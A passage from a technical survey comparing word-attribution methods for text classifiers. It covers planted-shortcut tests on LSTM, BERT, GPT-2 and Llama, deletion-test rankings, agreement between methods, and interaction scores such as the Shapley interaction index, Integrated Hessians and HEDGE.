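(The printed formula subtracts the two sets in the opposite order, but the published ranks fit this version.) If a method ranks the context token first and the token #1 ninth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 9. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a rank equal to k.

Precision and mean rank can rate the same method differently. On Toxicity with a single token, the L2 gradient norm has a precision of only 0.37 for the LSTM, but its mean rank is 2. The token is usually ranked near the top, but precision at 1 gives a token ranked second the same score as one ranked last.

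### Results

Each cell in the table gives precision at k for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Integrated gradients use logits and 100 steps, and LIME replaces hidden words with the unknown-word token.

| Classifier | Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | .95 / .50 / .51 | 1.00 / .50 / .52 | .37 / .54 / .56 |
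| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 / .76 / .92 | 1.00 / .35 / .81 | 1.00 / .68 / .88 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / .72 / .83 | .99 / .67 / .80 | 1.00 / .95 / .95 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 / .87 / .71 | 1.00 / .71 / .79 | 1.00 / .71 / .78 |
| LSTM | LIME, 100 samples | .98 / .80 / .83 | .92 / .50 / .62 | .93 / .58 / .59 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 / .84 / .85 | 1.00 / .66 / .80 | 1.00 / .85 / .66 |
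| LSTM | Random order | .06 / .10 / .10 | .00 / .01 / .01 | .03 / .07 / .06 |
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | .99 / .99 / 1.00 | .99 / .87 / .96 | .99 / .99 / 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | .41 / .44 / .42 | .41 / .38 / .41 | .41 / .45 / .44 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | .29 / .58 / .31 | .59 / .35 / .50 | .41 / .43 / .47 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | .29 / .58 / .31 | .59 / .35 / .50 | .41 / .43 / .47 |
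| BERT | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | .79 / .27 / .14 | .28 / .47 / .27 | .36 / .46 / .18 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | .71 / .58 / .71 | .99 / .62 / .61 | .69 / .50 / .47 |
| BERT | LIME, 100 samples | .89 / .80 / .71 | .91 / .62 / .44 | .67 / .54 / .51 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 samples | .98 / .88 / .77 | .99 / .77 / .71 | 1.00 / .59 / .78 |

Success with one token does not reliably predict success with two. On the LSTM, gradient times input always finds the single token, but on IMDB its precision falls to 0.35 for the token in context. Its mean rank there is 212, worse than the 161 of a random order, so it must often place one of the two tokens near the bottom of the list. That token probably gets a negative score, since the ranking puts tokens that oppose the prediction last.

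The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot lower a token's rank in this way. It is by far the best method on BERT, where its mean rank, after rounding, is 2 for all the two-token shortcuts, the best possible value. The L1 norm does equally well. Averaging the same gradients gives precision of only 0.38 to 0.45, because positive and negative entries cancel. Another research group had used the mean to look for single-token shortcuts in SST-2 and found only 12% to 13% of them. Bastings and colleagues attribute that failure to the use of the mean.

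On the LSTM, the L2 norm finds about half of the planted tokens in every two-token test. In some of these tests, the LSTM may rely on only one token, which the checks do not rule out. But it must have responded to both in the token-in-context test on Toxicity, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline reach 0.95 there, and LIME reaches 0.96 when it deletes words instead of replacing them. The L2 norm therefore missed a token that mattered in that test. No single method is best for the LSTM across the two-token tests.

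Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. That would help to explain why the norm succeeds on BERT, but not why gradient times input fails. On BERT, gradient times input has the same precision as integrated gradients with a zero baseline in all nine tests, for both logits and probabilities. They conclude that integrated gradients with this baseline works as well with one step as with a thousand.

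Layer normalisation may be the cause. BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the first layer. If the software computed gradients with respect to the vectors before this step, halving a vector would not change the output. The class score would be constant along the straight line from zero to the text, except at its start, and all the gradients on the line would rank the tokens identically. The dot product of gradient and vector would also be almost zero for every token, because it measures sensitivity to changes in the vector's length, which have no effect. The gradient's norm would still reflect sensitivity in every other direction.

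Replacing the zero baseline with the mask token improves integrated gradients on BERT in most tests. With this change, they match the norm for the single token on IMDB but score lower in the other eight tests. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes little difference. Whether the method explains the logit or the probability matters only for integrated gradients. This is expected with two labels, because explaining the probability multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). At the full text, this factor is the same for every token and cannot change the ranking, but it varies along the path that integrated gradients follow. With the mask baseline, precision for the single token on Toxicity is 0.69 for logits and 0.27 for probabilities.

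LIME improves considerably between 100 and 1,000 samples and only slightly between 1,000 and 3,000. An IMDB review has about 200 tokens, so with 100 samples LIME has fewer samples than coefficients to estimate. Replacing words with the unknown-word token works better than using the mask token in almost all configurations. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token appeared during their classifiers' training on the task, while the mask token never did. But in the experiments of Hase and colleagues, the mask token was among the least disruptive replacements, so the best choice depends on the classifier's training.

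### What a correct ranking does not reveal

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 gradient norm for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of tokens. They also warn that word scores don't show the model's logic or how its inputs interact. A list with the context token and #1 at the top would look the same whether the classifier needed both tokens or either one was enough. For the ordered pair, a perfect method puts #0 and #1 at the top in both orders, even though the two orders have opposite labels. The developer learns which tokens to investigate but would then have to remove or swap them to find the rule.

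Precision at k also requires knowing how many tokens were planted, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut does not know. Even if a method ranks both tokens at the top, the list does not show that the shortcut has only two tokens.

On the "both needed" rule, every perturbation and gradient method worked through so far gives both words a positive score, either (2, 2) or (1, 1). In theory they should all pass, so their failures here come from noise, baselines, reductions and the way real networks compute the rule. None of the planted shortcuts follows the "either suffices" rule, where the plain gradient and leave-one-out give both words zero. A gradient norm that finds two tokens that are both needed could still miss two tokens when either suffices.

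The study left out attention weights and information-bottleneck scores. It covers English texts with two labels, and each result comes from a single trained classifier. Both types of classifier predate the large language models now in use.

### Later tests with planted words

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier studies planted only extreme shortcuts. They trained GPT-2 to classify short excerpts from IMDB reviews, using as shortcuts one actor's name that appeared only in positive reviews and another's that appeared only in negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the negative actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the positive actor's name into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

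They found that a few attention heads in the later layers caused much of this effect, and built a scoring method from them. For each head that strongly affects the label, the method multiplies a token's attention weight by the amount its value favours one label over the other, then adds up the products. Each product is the contribution $\alpha_t u_t$ from the single-head formula, whereas raw attention gives only $\alpha_t$. In the test, the head-based method and LIME both separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did. The head-based scores also left a wider gap between planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and they needed only one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

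This experiment did not plant an interaction, because a name is a single unit. But the researchers also looked at the rating "4/10", where the head-based method gives "10" a higher score than "4". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the rating's meaning is clear only at "10", and the score for "10" is for a position that already contains information about the "4". The researchers warn that, for the same reason, the final full stop could get the highest score in a text the model processes properly.

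Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, applied the test to a newer language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to give a fixed one-character reply whenever the prompt contains the rare word "Bumfuzzle". One version kept its other abilities, but a second, trained more aggressively, got only 8% of a set of maths problems right, compared with about 50% for the original model. The measure is the trigger word's total score divided by the sum of all positive scores, so 1 is ideal.

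| Method | Ordinary version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but their scores on the ordinary one are close to zero, even though its reply also depends on the trigger. So a method can look perfect on a model with an unusually clean shortcut and still be of little use on a more normal one.

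Like the earlier results, these place LIME above integrated gradients. On BERT, LIME with 3,000 samples matched or beat integrated gradients with a mask baseline in all nine tests. Neither of the later text experiments included the gradient norm, so they do not show whether its lead on BERT extends to newer models. They also planted only one name or word at a time, so the 2022 shortcuts remain the more demanding test of words that work together.

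Integrated gradients did best overall in a different kind of test, which compared six methods on three classification tasks. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins sentences from different classes into one text and checks whether the scores for a class fall on the sentences that belong to it. A method scores well if it separates the evidence for different labels, which an unsigned norm cannot do. The correct answer is less certain than with a planted token, because a classifier may treat a sentence differently when other sentences surround it.

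Subject-verb agreement, the task on which Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout, is another source of known answers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that existing tests of this kind often use short artificial sentences, and provides a dataset of real ones. In these sentences too, grammar determines which word the model should use, but a correct prediction is only indirect evidence that the model used it.

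Known edits can also test scores for a model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied attribution methods to internal features of GPT-2. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the features that had changed with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the area was 0.52. The methods' scores also matched each other much better than they matched the measured effects of changing the features, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

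### Known rules with interacting inputs

Most tests that do include interactions use small networks and artificial inputs, so the rule is known for certain but the setting is less like real text. Lee and colleagues built networks by hand that compute, among other rules, whether all of ten inputs are true or whether any is. When all ten are true, the attribution they count as correct divides the output equally among the inputs under both rules. Integrated gradients match it exactly, while gradient times input has a mean squared error of 0.09 on the "all" rule and 3.29 on the "any" rule.

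Under that standard, methods that divide a total equally score better, and the plain gradient's different responses to the two rules count as errors. Another of their tests uses a switch that changes the weight of a second input, much as "not" changes the effect of "good". The correct answer in that test gives the switch no credit. For "not good", this would mean 0 for "not" and −2 for "good", whereas the Shapley values are −2 and 0. Sampled Shapley values therefore had an error of 0.07 on the hand-built network, while integrated gradients had none. Even when the rule is fully known, the ranking of methods depends on how the researchers chose to divide credit for the interaction.

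Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoid some of this difficulty by checking only the order of the scores. They trained small transformers and convolutional networks on 21 datasets built from "and", "or" and "exclusive or", and added inputs that don't affect the label. A method fails on an example if an input needed for the label scores below the highest-scored irrelevant input. If several inputs are redundant, only one of them has to score high enough.

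For networks that had learned the rules perfectly, integrated gradients failed on 26% of examples on average, the lowest rate of 14 methods. KernelSHAP failed on 45% and attention on 48%, though the attention figure covers only transformers. Integrated gradients did best when the researchers ignored the sign of the scores, which is consistent with the success of the unsigned norm on BERT. No method consistently captured all the needed inputs for any group of rules.

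"Exclusive or" was generally the hardest rule for the methods. For inputs a and b, its output is a + b − 2ab, which is 1 if exactly one input is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each input raises the output by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second. The Shapley values are therefore (0, 0), and so are the integrated gradients from an empty baseline, although removing either input would change the output.

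## Head-to-head deletion tests and why their rankings differ

Researchers use planted shortcuts to test attribution methods on patterns they designed. For ordinary text, where nobody knows which words the classifier used, most comparisons rely on deletion tests, and their results conflict. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

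### Gradients in front in 2020

Atanasova and colleagues compared several kinds of method across both tasks and architectures, which earlier studies had rarely done. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on sentence pairs from e-SNLI (a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the deciding words), on film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and on tweets. The perturbation methods were leave-one-out with zero vectors, sampled Shapley values and LIME. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Each gradient method had two versions, one using the mean and one using the L2 norm.

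Atanasova and colleagues defined five criteria:

- agreement with the words that annotators marked;
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence;
- faithfulness, from a deletion test that masks 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the tokens;
- whether two trained copies of a network get similar scores when their internal activations are similar;
- whether two texts get similar scores when they produce similar activations in one network.

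A gradient method with the L2 norm had the best average over these criteria in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and LIME had the best in the other two. The average includes agreement with annotators, which measures plausibility. For BERT, the deletion test alone gave the following areas under the performance curve (lower is better).

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
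|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |

The L2 norm was also the best choice for BERT in the planted-shortcut tests. But on the long film reviews, the best gradient method only matched a random order, and the perturbation methods did worse than random. Results on these reviews also varied widely across the five trained copies of BERT, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points for every method.

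A test that removes words does not necessarily favor leave-one-out, even though leave-one-out removes words too. Leave-one-out replaced one word at a time with a zero vector, while the test replaced many at once with mask tokens.

The study did not test attention weights or information-bottleneck methods. Jiang and colleagues' bottleneck method scored best in most of their own deletion tests on BERT that year, but the 2025 and 2026 comparisons below do not include it.

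### Attention combined with gradients

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested attention scores against Shapley values on BERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDb and AG News. Their own methods start from a table M that combines attention weights A with gradients G of the class logit with respect to those weights, averaged over L layers and H heads:

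$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} A^{\ell h} \circ \max(0,\, G^{\ell h})$$

The circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. Negative gradients become zero, so the scores include only evidence for the label. Eggen and colleagues then treat the tokens as players in a game and compute Shapley values from M. In their most successful version, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of its entries in the classification token's row. Each token adds the same amount to any set it joins, so its Shapley value is its own entry in that row, as they point out. The method is therefore equivalent to multiplying attention by the positive gradient, without the Shapley formula.

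The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). The tests masked or kept the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.6 here, because the formula divides by five and only three of its terms can be above zero.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .070 / .279 | .039 / .302 | .020 / .296 |
| Attention from the classification token | .134 / .221 | .133 / .237 | .087 / .208 |
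| Grad-SAM (sums M over all positions) | .152 / .191 | .115 / .229 | .086 / .201 |
| Attention times gradient, classification token | .227 / .153 | .236 / .208 | .144 / .170 |
| SHAP | .219 / .149 | .178 / .179 | .163 / .160 |

Overall, the Shapley-based scores computed from the classifier's outputs ranked first, gradient-weighted attention second and pure attention last. The exception was IMDb, where attention times gradient did better than SHAP when the test removed the top words but worse when the test kept them.

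Eggen and colleagues also asked whether attention between two words reflects their interaction. For selected sentences, they computed Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of a pair. Raw attention weights correlated with these values only weakly and inconsistently, while gradients with respect to the weights correlated more strongly, and in more layers and heads. Eggen and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and give no figures.

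### Ten measures, ten samples

Leave-one-out did much better in *DeepFaith*, where Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce explanations and compared it with eight existing methods on ten measures of faithfulness. The text classifiers were an LSTM and a transformer, each trained on IMDb and on AG News. The table gives each method's average rank over the ten measures, from 1 (best) to 9.

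| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Leave-one-out ("occlusion") | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Plain gradient | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
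| DeepLIFT | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Feature ablation | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.5 |

Gradient SHAP is a sampling-based variant of integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline input. Among the existing methods, leave-one-out ranked first or tied for first in three of the four settings.

The low ranks of LIME and KernelSHAP are weak evidence about the quality of those methods, because Guo and colleagues gave each only ten samples per text, far fewer than the number of words in a typical review. Leave-one-out and feature ablation both remove one feature at a time, yet their average ranks on the AG News transformer are 2.7 and 8.5, and the published settings do not explain the gap. DeepFaith had an advantage because it was trained on explanations filtered using the same ten measures.

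Averaging ranks across the deletion and insertion tests gives small differences in score the same weight as large ones. On the IMDb transformer, KernelSHAP was the worst of the nine methods in the deletion test, with an average remaining probability of 0.655 (lower is better). It was the best in the insertion test, which starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scored words first, with 0.819 (higher is better). But the insertion scores ranged only from 0.760 to 0.819, while the deletion scores ranged from 0.189 to 0.655.

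### How little the methods agree

When no test is decisive, another option is to check whether several methods agree. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured this in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, using Kendall's τ to compare rankings on DistilBERT and a recurrent network, with five datasets and 500 texts for each of three trained copies. A τ of 0.1 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The table shows the results for film reviews. "Attention" means rollout for DistilBERT and raw weights for the recurrent network.

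| Methods compared | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SST-2 | Recurrent, IMDb | Recurrent, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | .13 | .14 | .20 | .13 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | .11 | .29 | .65 | .50 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | .11 | .04 | .70 | .81 |
| Integrated gradients and gradient SHAP | .55 | .50 | .94 | .97 |

Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their rankings on DistilBERT are almost unrelated. Only methods that share most of their computation, such as integrated gradients and gradient SHAP, agree substantially there.

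Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement. For "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the average correlation between methods was 0.01, although nearly all of them highlighted "technically". Most words in a sentence matter little, and their importance ranking is close to arbitrary, but it counts as much in τ as the ranking of the top words.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods, because correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. The four two-word rules support this, since leave-one-out and the plain gradient agree perfectly on all of them, including the zeros for "superb, brilliant". Disagreement is equally weak evidence of a fault, because two methods can correctly measure different quantities.

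### Judging by eye

As an alternative, Neely and colleagues suggest that people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. Kancharla (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, using DistilBERT trained on SST-2. Integrated gradients gave stable scores and highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout often highlighted the classification token, punctuation and common words, while KernelSHAP's scores were noisy and changed with its configuration. Kancharla recommends integrated gradients but reports no numerical scores. Kancharla also judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, which is closer to measuring plausibility.

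A model can depart far from human reasoning. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then blanked out the questions. The model kept the same answer in 64.0% of cases. For many of these answers, a faithful heat-map would give the question little weight, so a person would probably call the heat-map wrong.

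They also object to judging methods by stability, another of Kancharla's criteria. One earlier study changed fewer than 10% of the words in a sentence, keeping its meaning and label, and concluded that LIME and integrated gradients were fragile because the rank correlation of the scores dropped by over 20%. But the classifier may have processed the new sentence differently, in which case the scores should change. The unchanged label is weak evidence that it didn't, since with two labels even random reasoning gives the same answer half the time. The objection does not apply to a method whose scores vary between runs on the same text and model.

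### A test that is itself an attribution method

Ju and colleagues' main criticism is that a deletion test compares one attribution method with another, since deleting a single word and recording the drop in probability gives that word's leave-one-out score. They demonstrated the consequences by comparing leave-one-out, Kim and colleagues' substitution method, and HEDGE (Chen and colleagues' method for scoring groups of words) on a BERT classifier for SST-2, changing 20% of the words in each sentence.

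| Test | Leave-one-out | Substitution | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words, AOPC (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words, area under curve (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Substitute top words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Substitute top words, area under curve (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Pad unimportant words, AOPC variant (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
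| Pad unimportant words, area variant (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method ranks highest when the test changes the text in the same way the method does. Leave-one-out deletes words, the substitution method samples replacements from BERT, and HEDGE replaces every word outside the group it is scoring with padding tokens. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank methods.

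The choice between deletion and substitution does not fully explain the rankings, since HEDGE came last in all four tests that removed the top words. It won only when the test kept the top words and padded the rest, which measures whether those words are sufficient. Resembling the test also helps a method only when the match is close. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, leave-one-out and the test both removed words but used different replacements, and leave-one-out did badly. In Eggen and colleagues' study, the exact Shapley values and the tests both used the mask token, which probably helped the Shapley values.

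### When removing the right word changes nothing

Redundant words cause a different error, even when everyone agrees on how to remove a word. Under the "either suffices" rule, "superb" and "brilliant" add 2 to the class score whether one or both are present. If a third word, "fun", independently adds 0.5, the full text scores 2.5. A sensible ranking puts "superb" and "brilliant" first because they account for 2 of that score, and the Shapley values (1, 1, 0.5) do so. Leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0.5) and ranks "fun" first, because deleting only "superb" or only "brilliant" doesn't change the score.

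A deletion test that removes only the top word favours leave-one-out. Deleting "superb" doesn't change the class score, because "brilliant" is still there, while deleting "fun" lowers it by 0.5. The table shows the drop in class score for each deletion, both in this case and in one where "must see", under the "both needed" rule, replaces "superb" and "brilliant".

| Rule for the pair | Delete one word of the pair | Delete "fun" | Keep only one word of the pair | Keep only "fun" |
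|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both needed | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Reporting sufficiency as well as comprehensiveness is useful because the two tests can mislead on different kinds of word interaction. When words are redundant, the sufficiency test gives the right answer because "superb" alone preserves most of the class score. With "must see", deletion identifies an important word, but keeping "must" without "see" preserves none of the score, so "fun" looks better on the sufficiency test. A method that does well on both tests is less likely to do so only because of one kind of interaction.

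Testing larger sets also helps. Averaged over all three removals, the Shapley order "superb, brilliant, fun" has an AOPC of (0 + 2 + 2.5)/3 = 1.5, and the leave-one-out order, which starts with "fun", has (0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5)/3 ≈ 1.17. Shapley values therefore score higher if the test continues to the end, although leave-one-out scores higher if it stops after one word.

The example also shows a limit of a theorem in the DeepFaith paper. Guo and colleagues show that a single set of scores can be optimal on all ten of their measures, provided that scores with a certain property exist. According to their proof, if one set of words has at least as high a total score as another, removing it must cause at least as large a drop. No scores can meet this condition in the example. Deleting "fun" causes a larger drop than deleting "brilliant", so "fun" needs the higher score. But deleting "superb" and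 "brilliant" causes a larger drop than deleting "superb" and "fun", so "brilliant" needs the higher score.

### Normalizing AOPC

AOPC can also differ between classifiers when both attributions are correct, even if the features don't interact. Edin and colleagues take two linear models with four features, both of which output 1 when every feature is present. The weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) in the first and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) in the second. A linear model's weights are its correct attribution, but deleting features in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies on fewer features. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare AOPC across models, including Chen and Ji's on VMASK and Hase and colleagues' on masked training.

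Their remedy is to rescale each text's AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could reach:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The printed normalization formula subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the minimum. After normalization, both linear models get a perfect 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every word order, and a text of just twelve words has 479 million of them. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds the orders word by word and keeps only the most extreme ones at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues report that normalization can radically change which model appears to have the most faithful explanations.

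Normalization helps less when comparing methods on one classifier. For a single text, it rescales the scores but cannot change which method comes first. It can change the average over many texts, because differences count for more on texts where the limits are close together. If every order of removal gives the same AOPC, as with "superb, brilliant" alone, the formula divides zero by zero. Normalization also does not address Ju and colleagues' criticism, because its limits are calculated by removing words in the same way as the test.

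### Retraining and masked training

Deletion tests can give a classifier texts unlike any it has seen. To address this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, mask the highest-scored tokens, train a new classifier on the masked texts, compute new scores and repeat. A method passes if performance falls further than it does with random masking. They tested four methods on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and with LSTMs that use attention, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. This is a reason not to look for one overall winner. However, each retrained classifier may rely on different words from the one a user wants explained.

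*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* avoids retraining by using one classifier that has learned to handle masked text. It still recomputes the scores after each round of masking, because redundancy would otherwise distort the result. For example, once "superb" is masked, leave-one-out gives "brilliant" its full score of 2. The test therefore evaluates a series of explanations, but a user normally sees only the first.

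Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply this idea in the original training of a large language model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, to reconstruct masked text. The model therefore learned from the start to treat a mask as missing information. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training on masks means that inputs with words removed resemble the training data, but it does not solve the problem of redundancy.

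## Scoring groups of words instead of single words

Redundancy between words remains a problem because a list of single-word scores cannot represent it. Interaction methods add scores for pairs or larger groups of words.

### The Shapley interaction index

In a longer text, the interaction of two words depends on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every choice of those other words:

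$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)\big]$$

As in the Shapley formula, F is the set of all n words. A two-word text has no words outside the pair, so the index equals the interaction, which is 0 for the sum rule, +2 for "must see", −2 for "superb, brilliant" and −4 for "not good". The index therefore distinguishes the first three rules, which all have Shapley values of (1, 1).

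The two Shapley values, the index and the output for the empty text together determine the whole rule. For "not good", subtracting half the index from each Shapley value gives each word's effect alone, which is −2 − (−2) = 0 for "not" and 0 − (−2) = 2 for "good".

Mardaoui and Garreau's decision tree for restaurant reviews uses three words. The index is +0.5 for the pair "about" and "everything", which have an effect only together. It is −0.5 for "food" paired with either of them, because "food" makes the other two redundant.

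But averaging can hide an interaction too. Suppose "must see" has a class score of 2, "not a must see" has −2, and every other combination of "not", "must" and "see" has 0. "Must" and "see" interact by +2 without "not" and by −2 with it, so their index is 0. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general definition, which covers groups of any size. It replaces the four-term difference with

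$$\Delta_S f(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, f(T \cup L)$$

where S is the group and T is the set of other words present. For the group "not", "must" and "see", this gives −2 − 2 = −4, which reveals the reversal that the pair's index misses.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians are the gradient counterpart of the index. Janizek and colleagues start from the observation that a word's integrated gradient is itself a differentiable function of the text. They can therefore apply integrated gradients a second time, to divide the score of word i among all the words. If a single number represents each word, the share of a different word j is

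$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,H_{ij}(\alpha\beta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Here $H_{ij}(t)$ is the mixed second derivative of the class score for words i and j, evaluated a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the text. Word i's own share, Γᵢᵢ, is its integrated gradient minus its shares with all the other words. All the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′).

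| Rule | Integrated gradients | Shapley interaction index | Γ for the pair | Γ for each word itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Both needed | (1, 1) | +2 | +0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Either suffices | (1, 1) | −2 | −0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Negation ("not", "good") | (−2, 0) | −4 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The mixed derivative equals the interaction under all four rules. The average of αβ is 1/4, so the pair's entry is a quarter of the interaction. This entry appears twice, as Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, so together they contain half of the interaction, and the other half remains in the words' own entries. Janizek and colleagues call the words' own entries main effects, which can mislead because "must" gets 0.5 although it has no effect without "see". The table does show that the zero for "good" is the sum of +1 for the word itself and −1 for its interaction with "not".

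Integrated Hessians also distinguish two cases of "exclusive or" that integrated gradients score identically. With an empty baseline, integrated gradients give both inputs zero whether both are absent or both are present. Integrated Hessians give 0 everywhere when both are absent, but 0.5 for each input and −0.5 for the pair when both are present. In Janizek and colleagues' trained network, the Hessian at the input itself would miss this difference, because the function is flat at all four data points.

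Networks with ReLU units need an adjustment because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network.

They also compared running times on 1,000 inputs to a small network. Integrated Hessians were slower than the alternatives with five features but scaled better, because a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel. They estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours with 500 features. On a DistilBERT review classifier, Integrated Hessians found a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny", although "painfully" had a negative score of its own.

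### HEDGE: cutting at the weakest interaction

A table of all pairs is hard to read, so Chen and colleagues use the index to build a hierarchy of phrases instead. Their method, HEDGE, works from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut, compute the index between the two parts it would create, treating the current spans as if they were words.
3. Make the cut with the lowest index.
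4. Score the two new spans, and repeat until every span is a single word.

The score of a span is the classifier's output for that span alone, with padding in place of everything else:

$$\psi(\text{span}) = p(\hat{y} \mid \text{span}) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} p(y' \mid \text{span})$$

The main example in the HEDGE paper is the negative review "a waste of good performance". LIME highlights "waste", and an earlier phrase-scoring method, contextual decomposition, highlights "waste of". Neither explains the role of "good" in a negative review. HEDGE gives its highest score to "waste of good", which shows that "waste" overrides "good".

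The scoring formula behaves similarly on "not good". The logits of 0, 2 and −2 give support scores for the negative label of 0 for "not", −0.76 for "good" and +0.76 for the whole phrase. The phrase therefore supports the negative label even though neither word does on its own.

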